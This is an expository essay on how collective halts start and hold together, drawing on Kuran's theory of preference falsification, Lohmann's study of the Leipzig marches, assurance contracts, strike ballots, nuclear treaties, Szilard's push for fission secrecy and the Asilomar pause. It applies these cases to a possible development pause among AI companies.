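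Companies can also tell each other their estimates. Morris and Shin show that two players can do this truthfully, and reach the best joint outcome, if a player who stays out does not gain when the other joins. Otherwise each has a reason to make success sound easier than it is, much like the firm that promises to halt without meaning to.

The theory also assumes that joining never becomes less attractive as others join. A developer that resumes work because its rivals have left the market violates this assumption. Reducing what developers lose by joining may then bring some in while giving others more reason to stay out.

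## Hidden willingness and sudden turns

The actors in a global game misjudge a joint action because their information is slightly wrong, but people can also misjudge one because others are hiding what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used this to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. He called it preference falsification when people publicly take a position that differs from their private view, the one they would take in a secret ballot.

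Each person in his model sides publicly with either the government or the opposition. One person's choice has almost no effect on who governs, so people ignore which side would govern better. They instead consider how others will treat them, which depends on how many people are on each side, and the discomfort of professing a view they don't hold.

For someone who privately opposes the government, this comes down to one comparison. Let P(k) be the penalty for dissenting openly when k others already do, after subtracting whatever support the dissenters give one another. The person speaks out when

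discomfort of staying silent > P(k).

The penalty falls as k rises, because a larger opposition offers more company and a weaker government has fewer favours to give. The person's threshold is the smallest k at which the penalty is lower than the discomfort.

Suppose ten people all privately oppose the government, and P(k) = 9 − k.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
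| Discomfort | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

A speaks out alone, because A's discomfort of 10 is greater than the penalty of 9. The other nine stay silent, because a second dissenter would face a penalty of 8 and none of them has a discomfort above 8. Then B learns of a friend's arrest, and B's discomfort rises from 8 to 9. B speaks out, which lowers the penalty for the next person to 7. C speaks out next, then D, and the rest follow in turn, down to J, who hardly minds the government but no longer faces any penalty. Public dissent has gone from one person to all ten, while average discomfort has risen only from 5.4 to 5.5.

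A small cut in the penalty can have the same effect. If P(k) were 8.5 − k, B and C would both follow A without any change in their views. Kuran thought looser repression helped start the revolutions in France in 1789 and Iran in 1978–79. The Shah of Iran had given the press more freedom and allowed civilians open trials in military tribunals, apparently to pre-empt US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. But more discontent may change nothing. In the example, A would still be alone even if all nine silent people reached a discomfort of 8.

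Some people who privately prefer the government may also switch once loyalty becomes more dangerous than opposition. Kuran used this to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on their supporters, because they cannot tell which ones would switch back. Similarly, a halt that every company has joined may include some that would leave at the first opportunity.

### Surprise before, inevitability after

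In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was telling close associates that the Shah would get through the crisis. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that he expected the revolution in Russia to come only after his own generation had died.

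Kuran argued that even well-informed people could not have seen how weak these governments were, because their opponents were keeping quiet. His measure of the hidden danger, revolutionary potential, is the share of the population that the opposition would gain minus the rise in its expected share needed to trigger the change. Suppose nobody openly opposes the government. If the opposition would settle at 80% once people expected it to exceed 50%, the potential is 0.3. If it would settle at 100% once they expected it to exceed 20%, the potential is 0.8. An observer would see unanimous support for the government in both cases.

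After a revolution, people talk freely about their old grievances, and many exaggerate how early they turned against the government, which gives historians plenty of evidence of discontent. Kuran added that people tend to look for large causes of large events, so they overlook a ruler's misjudgement or a run of coincidences. Some writers attribute the Iranian revolution to a fall in oil revenues after 1975, although Turkey, Brazil and India also had severe economic shocks in the 1970s without a revolution.

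Kuran's evidence is open to a similar doubt. Much of what he reported about private discontent in Iran came from accounts written after the Shah's fall. He acknowledged that people who served a fallen government have a strong incentive to claim that they did so unwillingly. He documented the surprise well, but it doesn't prove that the opposition was there all along, because people may have changed their minds during the upheaval.

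### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extended the theory to the East European revolutions of 1989. He argued that by hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

East Germans had a particular reason for caution because the regime had used force to put down a revolt by 500,000 of them in June 1953. Mass demonstrations were unheard of from then until 1989. On 4 September that year, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). From 25 September, people marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, according to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997). Turnout peaked on 6 November at more than 300,000, about 250 times the size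 of the gathering nine weeks earlier. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

In Kuran's theory, each march makes the next one safer to join. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, put more weight on what people learned from the marches. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which people infer from others' actions what those others know. Each march gave people who had stayed at home new evidence of how bad the regime was, which they could act on the following Monday.

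In Lohmann's account, people learn more about a regime from seeing moderates march than from seeing known radicals, who would march against almost any government. Suppose a woman watching from her window thinks there is a 20% chance that the regime is much worse than she had believed. If a radical has a 90% chance of marching either way, seeing him march leaves her estimate at 20%. Her moderate neighbour has a 40% chance of marching if the regime is that bad and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing him march raises her estimate to 50%, and seeing a second such neighbour, who decides independently, raises it to 80%.

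If the moderate neighbour stays at home, her estimate falls to 14%. A large march can therefore weaken a movement if people had expected a much larger one. By the same reasoning, rivals would learn more from a halt by a company that had long played down the danger than from a halt by one that had always warned of it.

The turnout figures fit both explanations. If Kuran is right, most of the November marchers already opposed the regime in August. If Lohmann is right, many came to oppose it as the marches went on, and an honest poll in August would have found fewer opponents.

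### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether correcting such a mistake changes behaviour. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but participants guessed, on average, that 63% of the others in the room would agree.

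The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| | Not shown the true figure | Shown the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
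| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in employment is not. The later results also depend on what husbands said over the telephone.

If mistaken beliefs were holding the men back, learning the true figure should mainly have affected those who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had not overestimated support. They fell from 30.9% to 28.2% among those who had, a drop that could easily be chance. These results fit the theory, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

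In a separate trial, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and a better-paid job interviewing people in shopping malls. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Hearing this raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to about 33%.

So pluralistic ignorance was holding some people back, but correcting it did not produce a sudden turn. About two-thirds of the men who saw the true figure still took the gift card. A man may think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that students underestimate support for women's employment. But it found markedly different patterns in answers to questions about how women's work affects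 the family.

A halt also differs from this experiment because the success of a halt may depend on how many people join, whereas a woman can take a job even if few others do. And each man in the experiment saw the figure on his own screen, so we can't tell from the results what a public announcement would have done.

Silence probably helps such mistakes persist. In another survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 703 married men how often the topic came up among male friends and relatives. Men who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. The mistakes may also cause the silence, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to avoid the subject.

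### When support is thin

Accurate information can also reveal that there is less support than people thought. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone expects 70% of the population to side with the opposition, but even then only 20% would want to. People lower their expectations, which discourages some of the 20%, and open opposition shrinks to nothing. In this case, even a rumour of mass support that everyone believed could not start a lasting revolution.

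This gives organisers a reason to avoid an honest count. Kuran described a revolutionary leader as someone who senses widespread discontent and then encourages the belief that almost everyone shares it. If the tipping point is 20% and people come to expect 30%, the exaggeration can be self-fulfilling. If an accurate count of 10% is published first, the attempt fails.

The same can happen among companies. A developer that will halt only if three others join it may be preparing to stop because it believes five are ready. If a confidential poll showed that only two were ready, the developer would drop its plan and avoid a damaging failure.

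Supporters of a halt can hide their doubts too. In a laboratory where most people praise caution, some staff may go along to keep their colleagues' respect, as Matza's delinquent boys went along with crime. An anonymous vote would show less support than conversation had suggested.

### What polls and ballots can reveal

People may shade their answers even in an anonymous survey. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this with a list experiment, a method that lets people answer without revealing which statements they support. One random group of men saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same three plus the statement about women working. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the added statement. That share was 80%, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly, so fear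 of disapproval probably did not distort the direct answers much.

The method needs hundreds of people, because a few unusual answers in a small group would obscure the difference. Anonymity also protects voters less in a small group. If seven companies vote anonymously and all seven favour a halt, everyone knows how each one voted. If only one does, that company learns that it is alone, and the others may guess which it was.

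A secret ballot also counts opinions rather than thresholds. In the earlier example, all ten people privately oppose the government, so a secret ballot would come out 10 to 0 both before and after B's change of mind, even though the number of public dissenters rises from one to ten. Similarly, hockey players' secret votes for a helmet rule could not show who would be willing to wear a helmet first.

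Asking people how many others they would need comes closer to what an organiser wants to know, but people risk nothing by answering a survey and may act differently when the time comes. Asking afterwards is no better. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig about the previous year's protests. Many said they had believed their own actions were politically influential, but they already knew the protests had succeeded, and Lohmann doubted they would have given the same answers if the protests had failed.

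Another of Lohmann's examples shows why forecasting is hard. Ten people will each gain 1 if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There are three equilibria. In the first, nobody takes part. In the second, only people with costs below about 0.036 take part, and the chance that at least three revolt is about 0.5%. In the third, everyone with a cost below about 0.28 takes part, and the chance is about 57%. A forecaster who knew exactly how costs were distributed would still need to know what the ten expected one another to do.

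Publishing a forecast can change those expectations. Kuran hoped researchers would eventually be able to track a society's revolutionary potential, but he warned that announcing a high figure might set off a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one.

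## Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

People often hide their willingness to join a halt because they fear halting alone. A conditional pledge reduces that risk. Each signer promises to halt if at least k actors, including themselves, have signed. If fewer than k sign, nobody has to halt.

A threshold counts only the other participants, so a pledge with k = 5 guarantees each signer at least four others, which is enough for any actor with a threshold of 4 or lower. Such an actor loses nothing by signing. If fewer than four others sign, the pledge lapses and the actor's signature makes no difference. If exactly four others sign, the actor's signature brings about a halt large enough to meet its threshold. If more than four sign, the halt happens anyway, and the actor would rather take part.

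This works only if signing itself has no downside and the pledge binds everyone who signs. The others' halting must also not harm the actor, and the actor, unlike Granovetter's cautious rioter, must not lose interest as more join.

### Getting past a gap

Among the seven developers with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the cascade stopped at the lowest equilibrium, with only one developer halting. Under a pledge with k = 7, each signer has to halt only if six others do too, which meets even the highest threshold. All seven can therefore safely sign and move straight to the highest equilibrium, in which they all halt.

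A pledge that binds once k actors sign can succeed if at least k actors have thresholds of k − 1 or lower. These developers meet that condition for every k from 3 to 7. With k = 3, the developer with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 sign and halt, and the other four then halt one by one without signing. This pledge needs only three signatures, but the organiser has to know where the gap in the thresholds is.

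An organiser who doesn't know the developers' thresholds could ask for them in confidence, start with the whole group, and keep removing any developer whose threshold is higher than the number of others left. Suppose six developers report 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the seventh will never halt. The organiser removes the seventh, and then the developer with threshold 6, because only five others remain. Each of the remaining five has four companions, so they all halt. A pledge with k = 7 would have failed. But a developer might exaggerate its threshold to draw in more rivals.

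Even when signing is safe, developers may not bother to do it. A developer that expects the pledge to fail loses nothing by staying out, and if all developers expect failure, none of them sign.

### When people can leave it to others

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike before a flood. A dike that is too low is useless. The table shows what one resident gains under three rules.

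| Rule | Helps, but too few others do | Stays home, and too few others help | Helps, and enough others do | Stays home, but enough others help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People just start building | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a resident has two reasons to stay at home: the effort may be wasted, or the others may manage without help. The second rule is an assurance contract, in which people contribute only if there are enough contributors to do the job. It removes the first reason, but a resident still gains 50 by letting the others build. The third rule removes both reasons, because nobody can have the dike without helping.

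The third rule also works in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two firms. Suppose A and B can sign an enforceable pledge that takes effect only if both sign. A gets 3 if both sign and 2 otherwise, so it loses nothing by signing. The same is true of B, although neither firm would halt without the pledge.

However, a single refusal then defeats the plan, and everyone staying at home is still an equilibrium. In a town of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces the dike. If agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, only two equilibria remain, one in which everyone agrees and one in which nobody does.

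The threat to call off a halt unless everyone signs may also be empty. In the earlier example with a step at three, any three of the five developers could secure the whole benefit by halting. Suppose the five draw up a pledge that binds only if all of them sign, and E refuses. The other four would still gain by halting, so E has good reason to expect them to.

### Paying signers when a pledge fails

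Tabarrok's solution is that if too few people agree to contribute, those who did agree are paid. In his dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur offers to produce something worth V to each person if at least K people accept. If they do, each accepter pays S. If fewer do, each accepter pays nothing and receives a bonus, F.

In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok uses a good worth $100 to each person, at a price of $80. Suppose there are ten people, all ten must accept, and the bonus is $5. One person's gains are then:

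| | At least one other person declines | All nine others accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, without a bonus | $0 | $20 |
| Accept, with a bonus | $5 | $20 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

With the bonus, accepting pays more than declining, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. If all ten people see this, they all accept and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent the run that would make the payment necessary.

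If nine people paying $89 each would be enough, people again have a reason to free ride. Someone who expects the other nine to accept gains $100 by declining and only $11 by accepting. Tabarrok shows that exactly nine people then accept in every equilibrium where each person makes a definite choice, though each would prefer to be the one who declines. The good still gets produced, because anyone who expects the contract to fail will accept to collect the bonus.

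The bonus can also backfire. If the good is worth less to people than its price, they stop signing one short of the required number and collect their bonuses. A sponsor who offers bonuses for a halt that the companies don't want could therefore end up paying almost all of them without getting a halt.

The bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* describes a version that limits the sponsor's risk. Ten villagers each lose $1 worth of time and trouble by taking part, and the sponsor puts up $20, which the signers share if anyone refuses. Even if nine sign, each gets $2.22, which is more than the $1 they lose. A company that annoys its investors by signing might need a far larger bonus.

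Tabarrok's contract works less well when the entrepreneur doesn't know how much each person values the good. In his example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. By his formula, an entrepreneur facing 100 such people can expect to earn about 2 from a good worth 50 to them in total, even if it costs nothing to produce. With 10,000 people, the entrepreneur can expect about 20 from a good worth 5,000. The profit comes from the chance that each signature is decisive, which shrinks as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* objects that such contracts can't raise much unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Identifying who values the good that much is easier with seven companies than with thousands of employees.

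### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea with students in groups of ten. Each student had a private value for a project, drawn at random between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to raise 300, and everyone could watch the total grow. If the group succeeded, all ten received their values, even those who had given nothing. If it failed, contributors got their money back. In some campaigns, they also got a bonus of 20% of what they had contributed.

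| | No bonus | Bonus for offers at any time | Bonus for offers in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Median time until one more contributor could profitably finish the job | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |

The last row covers only campaigns that reached that point. Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. When the bonus was available throughout, many students waited until the final seconds to give, and some campaigns failed because too few of them gave in time. Limiting the bonus to the first minute led students to give earlier, and they kept giving after it expired.

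Without a bonus, students who saw little early giving were less likely to give later. In the simplest theory, early offers shouldn't have mattered, because failed campaigns returned the money. Cason and colleagues think the students took a slow start as a sign that others meant to free-ride.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes of refund bonuses in the laboratory that "they work!" The bonuses clearly helped, but a third of campaigns still failed under the best design in the table, even though every project was worth well over its cost. Tabarrok and Zubrickas were also testing a mechanism they had developed. Students in the experiment could make up for a missing contribution by giving more, but a developer that has already halted can't halt again on a rival's behalf.

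People may also learn something about the organiser from a bonus. In another experiment, reported in *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), entrepreneurs chose whether to offer bonuses to investors. Those with good projects offered them more than twice as often as those with bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of projects without them. A sponsor who must pay if a halt fails has a similar reason to offer a bonus only when support looks strong.

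### Strike ballots

Unions have long used ballots to find out whether enough members will act before asking any of them to stop work. On British ballot papers, members say whether they are prepared to take part in a strike. A yes vote is close to a conditional pledge, since the strike goes ahead only if enough others vote for it. It doesn't oblige the member to strike, but members who strike after a valid ballot have some legal protection against dismissal.

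Britain's Trade Union Act 2016 also required at least half of the eligible members to vote. In June 2023, 84% of the nurses who voted in the Royal College of Nursing's ballot in England supported more strikes, but turnout was only about 43%, so the union could not lawfully call any.

Under a 50% turnout rule, opponents may do better not to vote. In a union of 1,000 members, a ballot with 490 votes in favour and none against would fail. If ten opponents also voted, turnout would reach 50% and the ballot would pass. A low turnout therefore doesn't show how many of the missing voters were against.

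In the United States, a vote to authorise a strike often strengthens a union's bargaining position without leading to a strike. In June 2023, 97% of the Teamsters members who voted at the parcel company UPS authorised a strike. The union reached a tentative contract the following month, and the strike never took place. A conditional pledge would have started the strike automatically, leaving the union's leaders less room to bargain.

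### Kyoto and the test ban

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had two conditions, according to the United Nations. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and they had to include enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

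The United States, which had produced about 36% of those emissions, withdrew its support in 2001. Russia's ratification then became vital because Russia accounted for 17% (UN News, *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force*, 2005). Without these two countries, the others could reach only about 47%. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

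Kyoto could therefore take effect without the United States, its largest industrialised emitter, but it then needed Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. The two conditions applied only to the start, so the protocol stayed in force for the other parties when Canada later withdrew.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter condition, because 44 named states must all ratify it. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* identifies them as the states that had nuclear research or power reactors when the treaty was negotiated. If each state had independently been 98% likely to ratify, the chance of all 44 doing so would have been only 41%.

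By September 2026, the treaty had 179 parties but lacked nine of the 44 required ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association.

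Yet countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Most governments have evidently had reasons not to test even though the treaty isn't in force. Signatories also have a duty not to act against its purpose. This restraint may not last, since in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required ratification by any 50 states and took effect in 2021. By late 2026 it had 75 parties, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Counting every state equally made the treaty easier to start, but it also let the treaty take effect without any of the states that had nuclear weapons to give up.

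### Setting the terms

A halt among AI companies would face the same trade-off in choosing k. If each of seven developers is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all seven sign is 48%. The chance is 85% that at least six sign and 97% that at least five do. A lower k makes the pledge more likely to take effect, but allows one or two developers to keep working and perhaps take the others' customers. Organisers can limit this by requiring particular developers to sign, or by requiring the signatories to hold a minimum share of the industry's computing power, as Kyoto did with emissions.

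Signing is also safer if the names stay secret until the pledge takes effect. A trusted third party can hold the signatures, publish all the names at once when the count reaches k, and destroy the list if it never does. Employees have the most to fear from a leak, and a pledge proposed for AI researchers would have to deal with that risk. But secrecy hides the early support that encouraged the students in the experiment. Organisers could publish a running count without names, though a low count may discourage people and a high one may make them think their signatures aren't needed.

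Someone still has to check who the signers are. If an opponent can add false names, the pledge may bind the real signers before enough of them have joined. A work email address can show that a signer is an employee, but using one may alert the employer. A company's signature means little unless the person signing has the authority to stop the work, which may require a board vote.

A deadline prevents signatures from remaining in force after circumstances have changed. It also settles when a pledge has failed, so a sponsor knows when to pay any bonuses. The test-ban treaty has no deadline, and its supporters have waited 30 years for the missing states. But a deadline can encourage people to wait until the last moment, and a public failure to meet it may make a second attempt harder. An earlier cut-off for bonuses can reduce the last-minute rush, as it did in the experiment.

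Letting people withdraw before the pledge takes effect makes them more willing to sign, but gives the other signers less to rely on. The organiser could allow withdrawals until a fixed date and then confirm the final list to everyone at once. After that, requiring notice from anyone who wants to withdraw gives the others time to respond. The test-ban treaty would require a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and an explanation, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty CTBT* (2026).

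When k is high, one departure can lead to several more. Suppose all seven developers have halted under a pledge with k = 7, and the one with threshold 3 leaves. The developer with threshold 6 now has only five companions and wants to leave too, followed by those with thresholds 5 and 4. If the pledge releases everyone once the number falls below seven, the halt could quickly shrink to three developers. If it doesn't, developers may have to keep halting when they no longer want to, which makes them warier of signing.

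How much enforcement a pledge needs depends on the game. In an assurance game, trust among the signers may be enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 1 by breaking its promise while the other halts. If each firm puts down a deposit of more than 1 that it loses if it resumes work, keeping the promise becomes the better choice. For a pause agreement among AI companies, the deposit would have to exceed what a company could gain by training a new model while its rivals paused, and someone would have to be able to detect the training.

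## Keeping a halt in force: earlier strikes and moratoria

Each member of a halt also has a staying threshold, the smallest number of other participants it needs in order to remain. This is often lower than the number it needed to join, because leaving has drawbacks. A company that resumes work breaks a public promise, and a striker who returns has to walk past the pickets.

Suppose seven developers with joining thresholds of 0 to 6 have all halted, and each will now stay with one companion fewer than it needed to join. Their staying thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with a staying threshold of 2 gets a new chief executive, who resumes work. The other six still have five companions each, so nobody follows, but the developer that needs five now has none to spare. Then the developer with a staying threshold of 1 runs short of money and resumes work. The remaining five have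 four companions each, so the developer that needs five leaves. The one that needs four follows, and then the one that needs three, which leaves only two.

Members who foresee such a collapse may leave even earlier, because the first to resume work gets a head start.

### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

When a developer leaves openly, the others can respond at once, so it may do better to stay in the halt officially and resume work in secret. Suppose the developer gets g more per period by working in secret than by halting honestly. After k periods the others find out and resume work for good, and from then on the developer gets v less per period than if the halt had lasted. A payoff one period from now is worth D times the same payoff today, where D is the discount factor.

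The cheat gains g in each of the first k periods, which is worth

g + gD + … + gD^(k−1) = g(1 − D^k)/(1 − D).

It then loses v in every later period, which costs it

vD^k + vD^(k+1) + … = vD^k/(1 − D).

The halt holds when the gain is no larger than the loss. Multiplying both by 1 − D gives

g(1 − D^k) ≤ vD^k.

With g = 3, v = 1 and D = 0.9, the halt survives a detection lag of two periods but not three.

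| Periods before the others find out | D^k | Gain, 3(1 − D^k) | Loss, D^k | Does the halt hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.570 | 0.810 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.813 | 0.729 | No |

Doubling the later loss to 2 would extend the tolerable lag to four periods, while doubling the gain to 6 would cut it to one. Impatience also shortens the tolerable lag. If a developer sees a 10% chance in each period that some rival will win the race for good, after which nothing the developer does will matter, its D falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the halt survives a lag of only one period.

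In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two firms, a firm that cheats gets 4 instead of 3, then 2 once both have resumed. So g and v are both 1, and with D = 0.9 the halt holds with a lag of six periods. In the assurance game, cheating has a lower payoff than halting even if nobody ever finds out, so members watch one another only to make sure the others are still halting.

The condition depends on a threat that the others may not carry out. If they would rather keep halting after they catch a cheat, v is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. If the cheat keeps the lead it built in secret, v is smaller than it looks. A known end date also weakens the threat, because the others won't catch a developer in time if it starts cheating in the last k periods. For AI companies, k would depend on how quickly outsiders could detect secret training.

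### Withholding fission results

Past halts provide some evidence, but people remember the successes more than the failures. Suppose 3 of 20 attempts succeed, and historians record all 3 successes but only 2 of the 17 failures. The success rate in the historical record is then 60%, while the true rate is 15%. A few failures become famous because of their consequences, but a proposal that nobody joins usually leaves only some letters.

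In 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote letters proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his proposed chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Few people would know of this attempt if Szilard had not tried again in 1939, after the discovery that uranium atoms can split.

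A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split more. By mid-March 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and a group around Enrico Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard wanted every laboratory outside the dictatorships to hold back such results. Under his plan, scientists would submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would receive copies.

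Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view and asked the Physical Review to delay the Columbia papers. Leading physicists in Britain and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The editor of the Physical Review, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined, which left the French as the main group outside the plan.

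Joliot's group knew very little of this. In February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that he would cable if anyone agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote, without mentioning secrecy, and for weeks no cable came. The French published their first result in March. At the end of that month Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, sent a telegram asking them to hold back further papers. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan.

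They also thought the news was already public in America. A February press release had reported neutrons seen by the Carnegie group, but these were a harmless side effect of fission, not the neutrons that mattered for a chain reaction. Joliot cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late. Szilard explained the mistake, and Joliot replied that he would publish.

The delay at Columbia had lasted only a few weeks. George Pegram, the senior physicist there who had to decide, did not know how many laboratories had agreed and concluded that secrecy was hopeless. On 22 April, Nature printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments.

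Joliot had poor evidence of an agreement among leading American and British physicists, although Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, that Joliot had refused to join one. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. A letter from Fermi would have been especially informative because he had opposed secrecy, much as onlookers learn more from a moderate's presence at a march than from a radical's.

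Better information might still not have persuaded the French. They also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if others published first, and they expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany anyway. Szilard also had little means of penalizing a refusal. He argued that Joliot would change his mind if the Americans kept their papers from him while reading his, but nobody could make a result secret again once it was in print.

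### The secrecy of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding work of military interest. American physicists mostly went on publishing, though Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. Pegram eventually asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and tried to use heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it.

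In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee would pass sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, American journals were printing only the fission papers his committee considered harmless.

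Breit's plan needed the agreement of a few editors rather than every laboratory, and the editors could stop a breach before it did damage. In the formula, a cheat who tried to publish through them had no undetected period in which to gain. The secrecy outlasted the war. The Physical Review published the discovery of plutonium only several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a summary by karvind on the website Slashdot.

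One important paper got out while Breit was setting up his plan, a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in the Physical Review of 15 June 1940 that described the first step towards making plutonium. They hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit to win support. An exit from a halt need not start a cascade if the other participants recognise it as a mistake.

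### Two pauses in biology

The biochemist Paul Berg met with a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974 to discuss recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. On 26 July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and drew up guidelines under which the work could resume.

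For seven months, the halt depended on the cooperation of every scientist able to do these experiments. Many protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied. Scientists had little to gain by cheating, because they could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would expose them. They could also carry on with other work, and Stanford University filed a patent on the basic techniques during the pause.

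It is hard to be sure that every laboratory complied, though. One could have gained a few months on its rivals by quietly doing a forbidden experiment and publishing it after the conference as new work, and this might have gone unnoticed.

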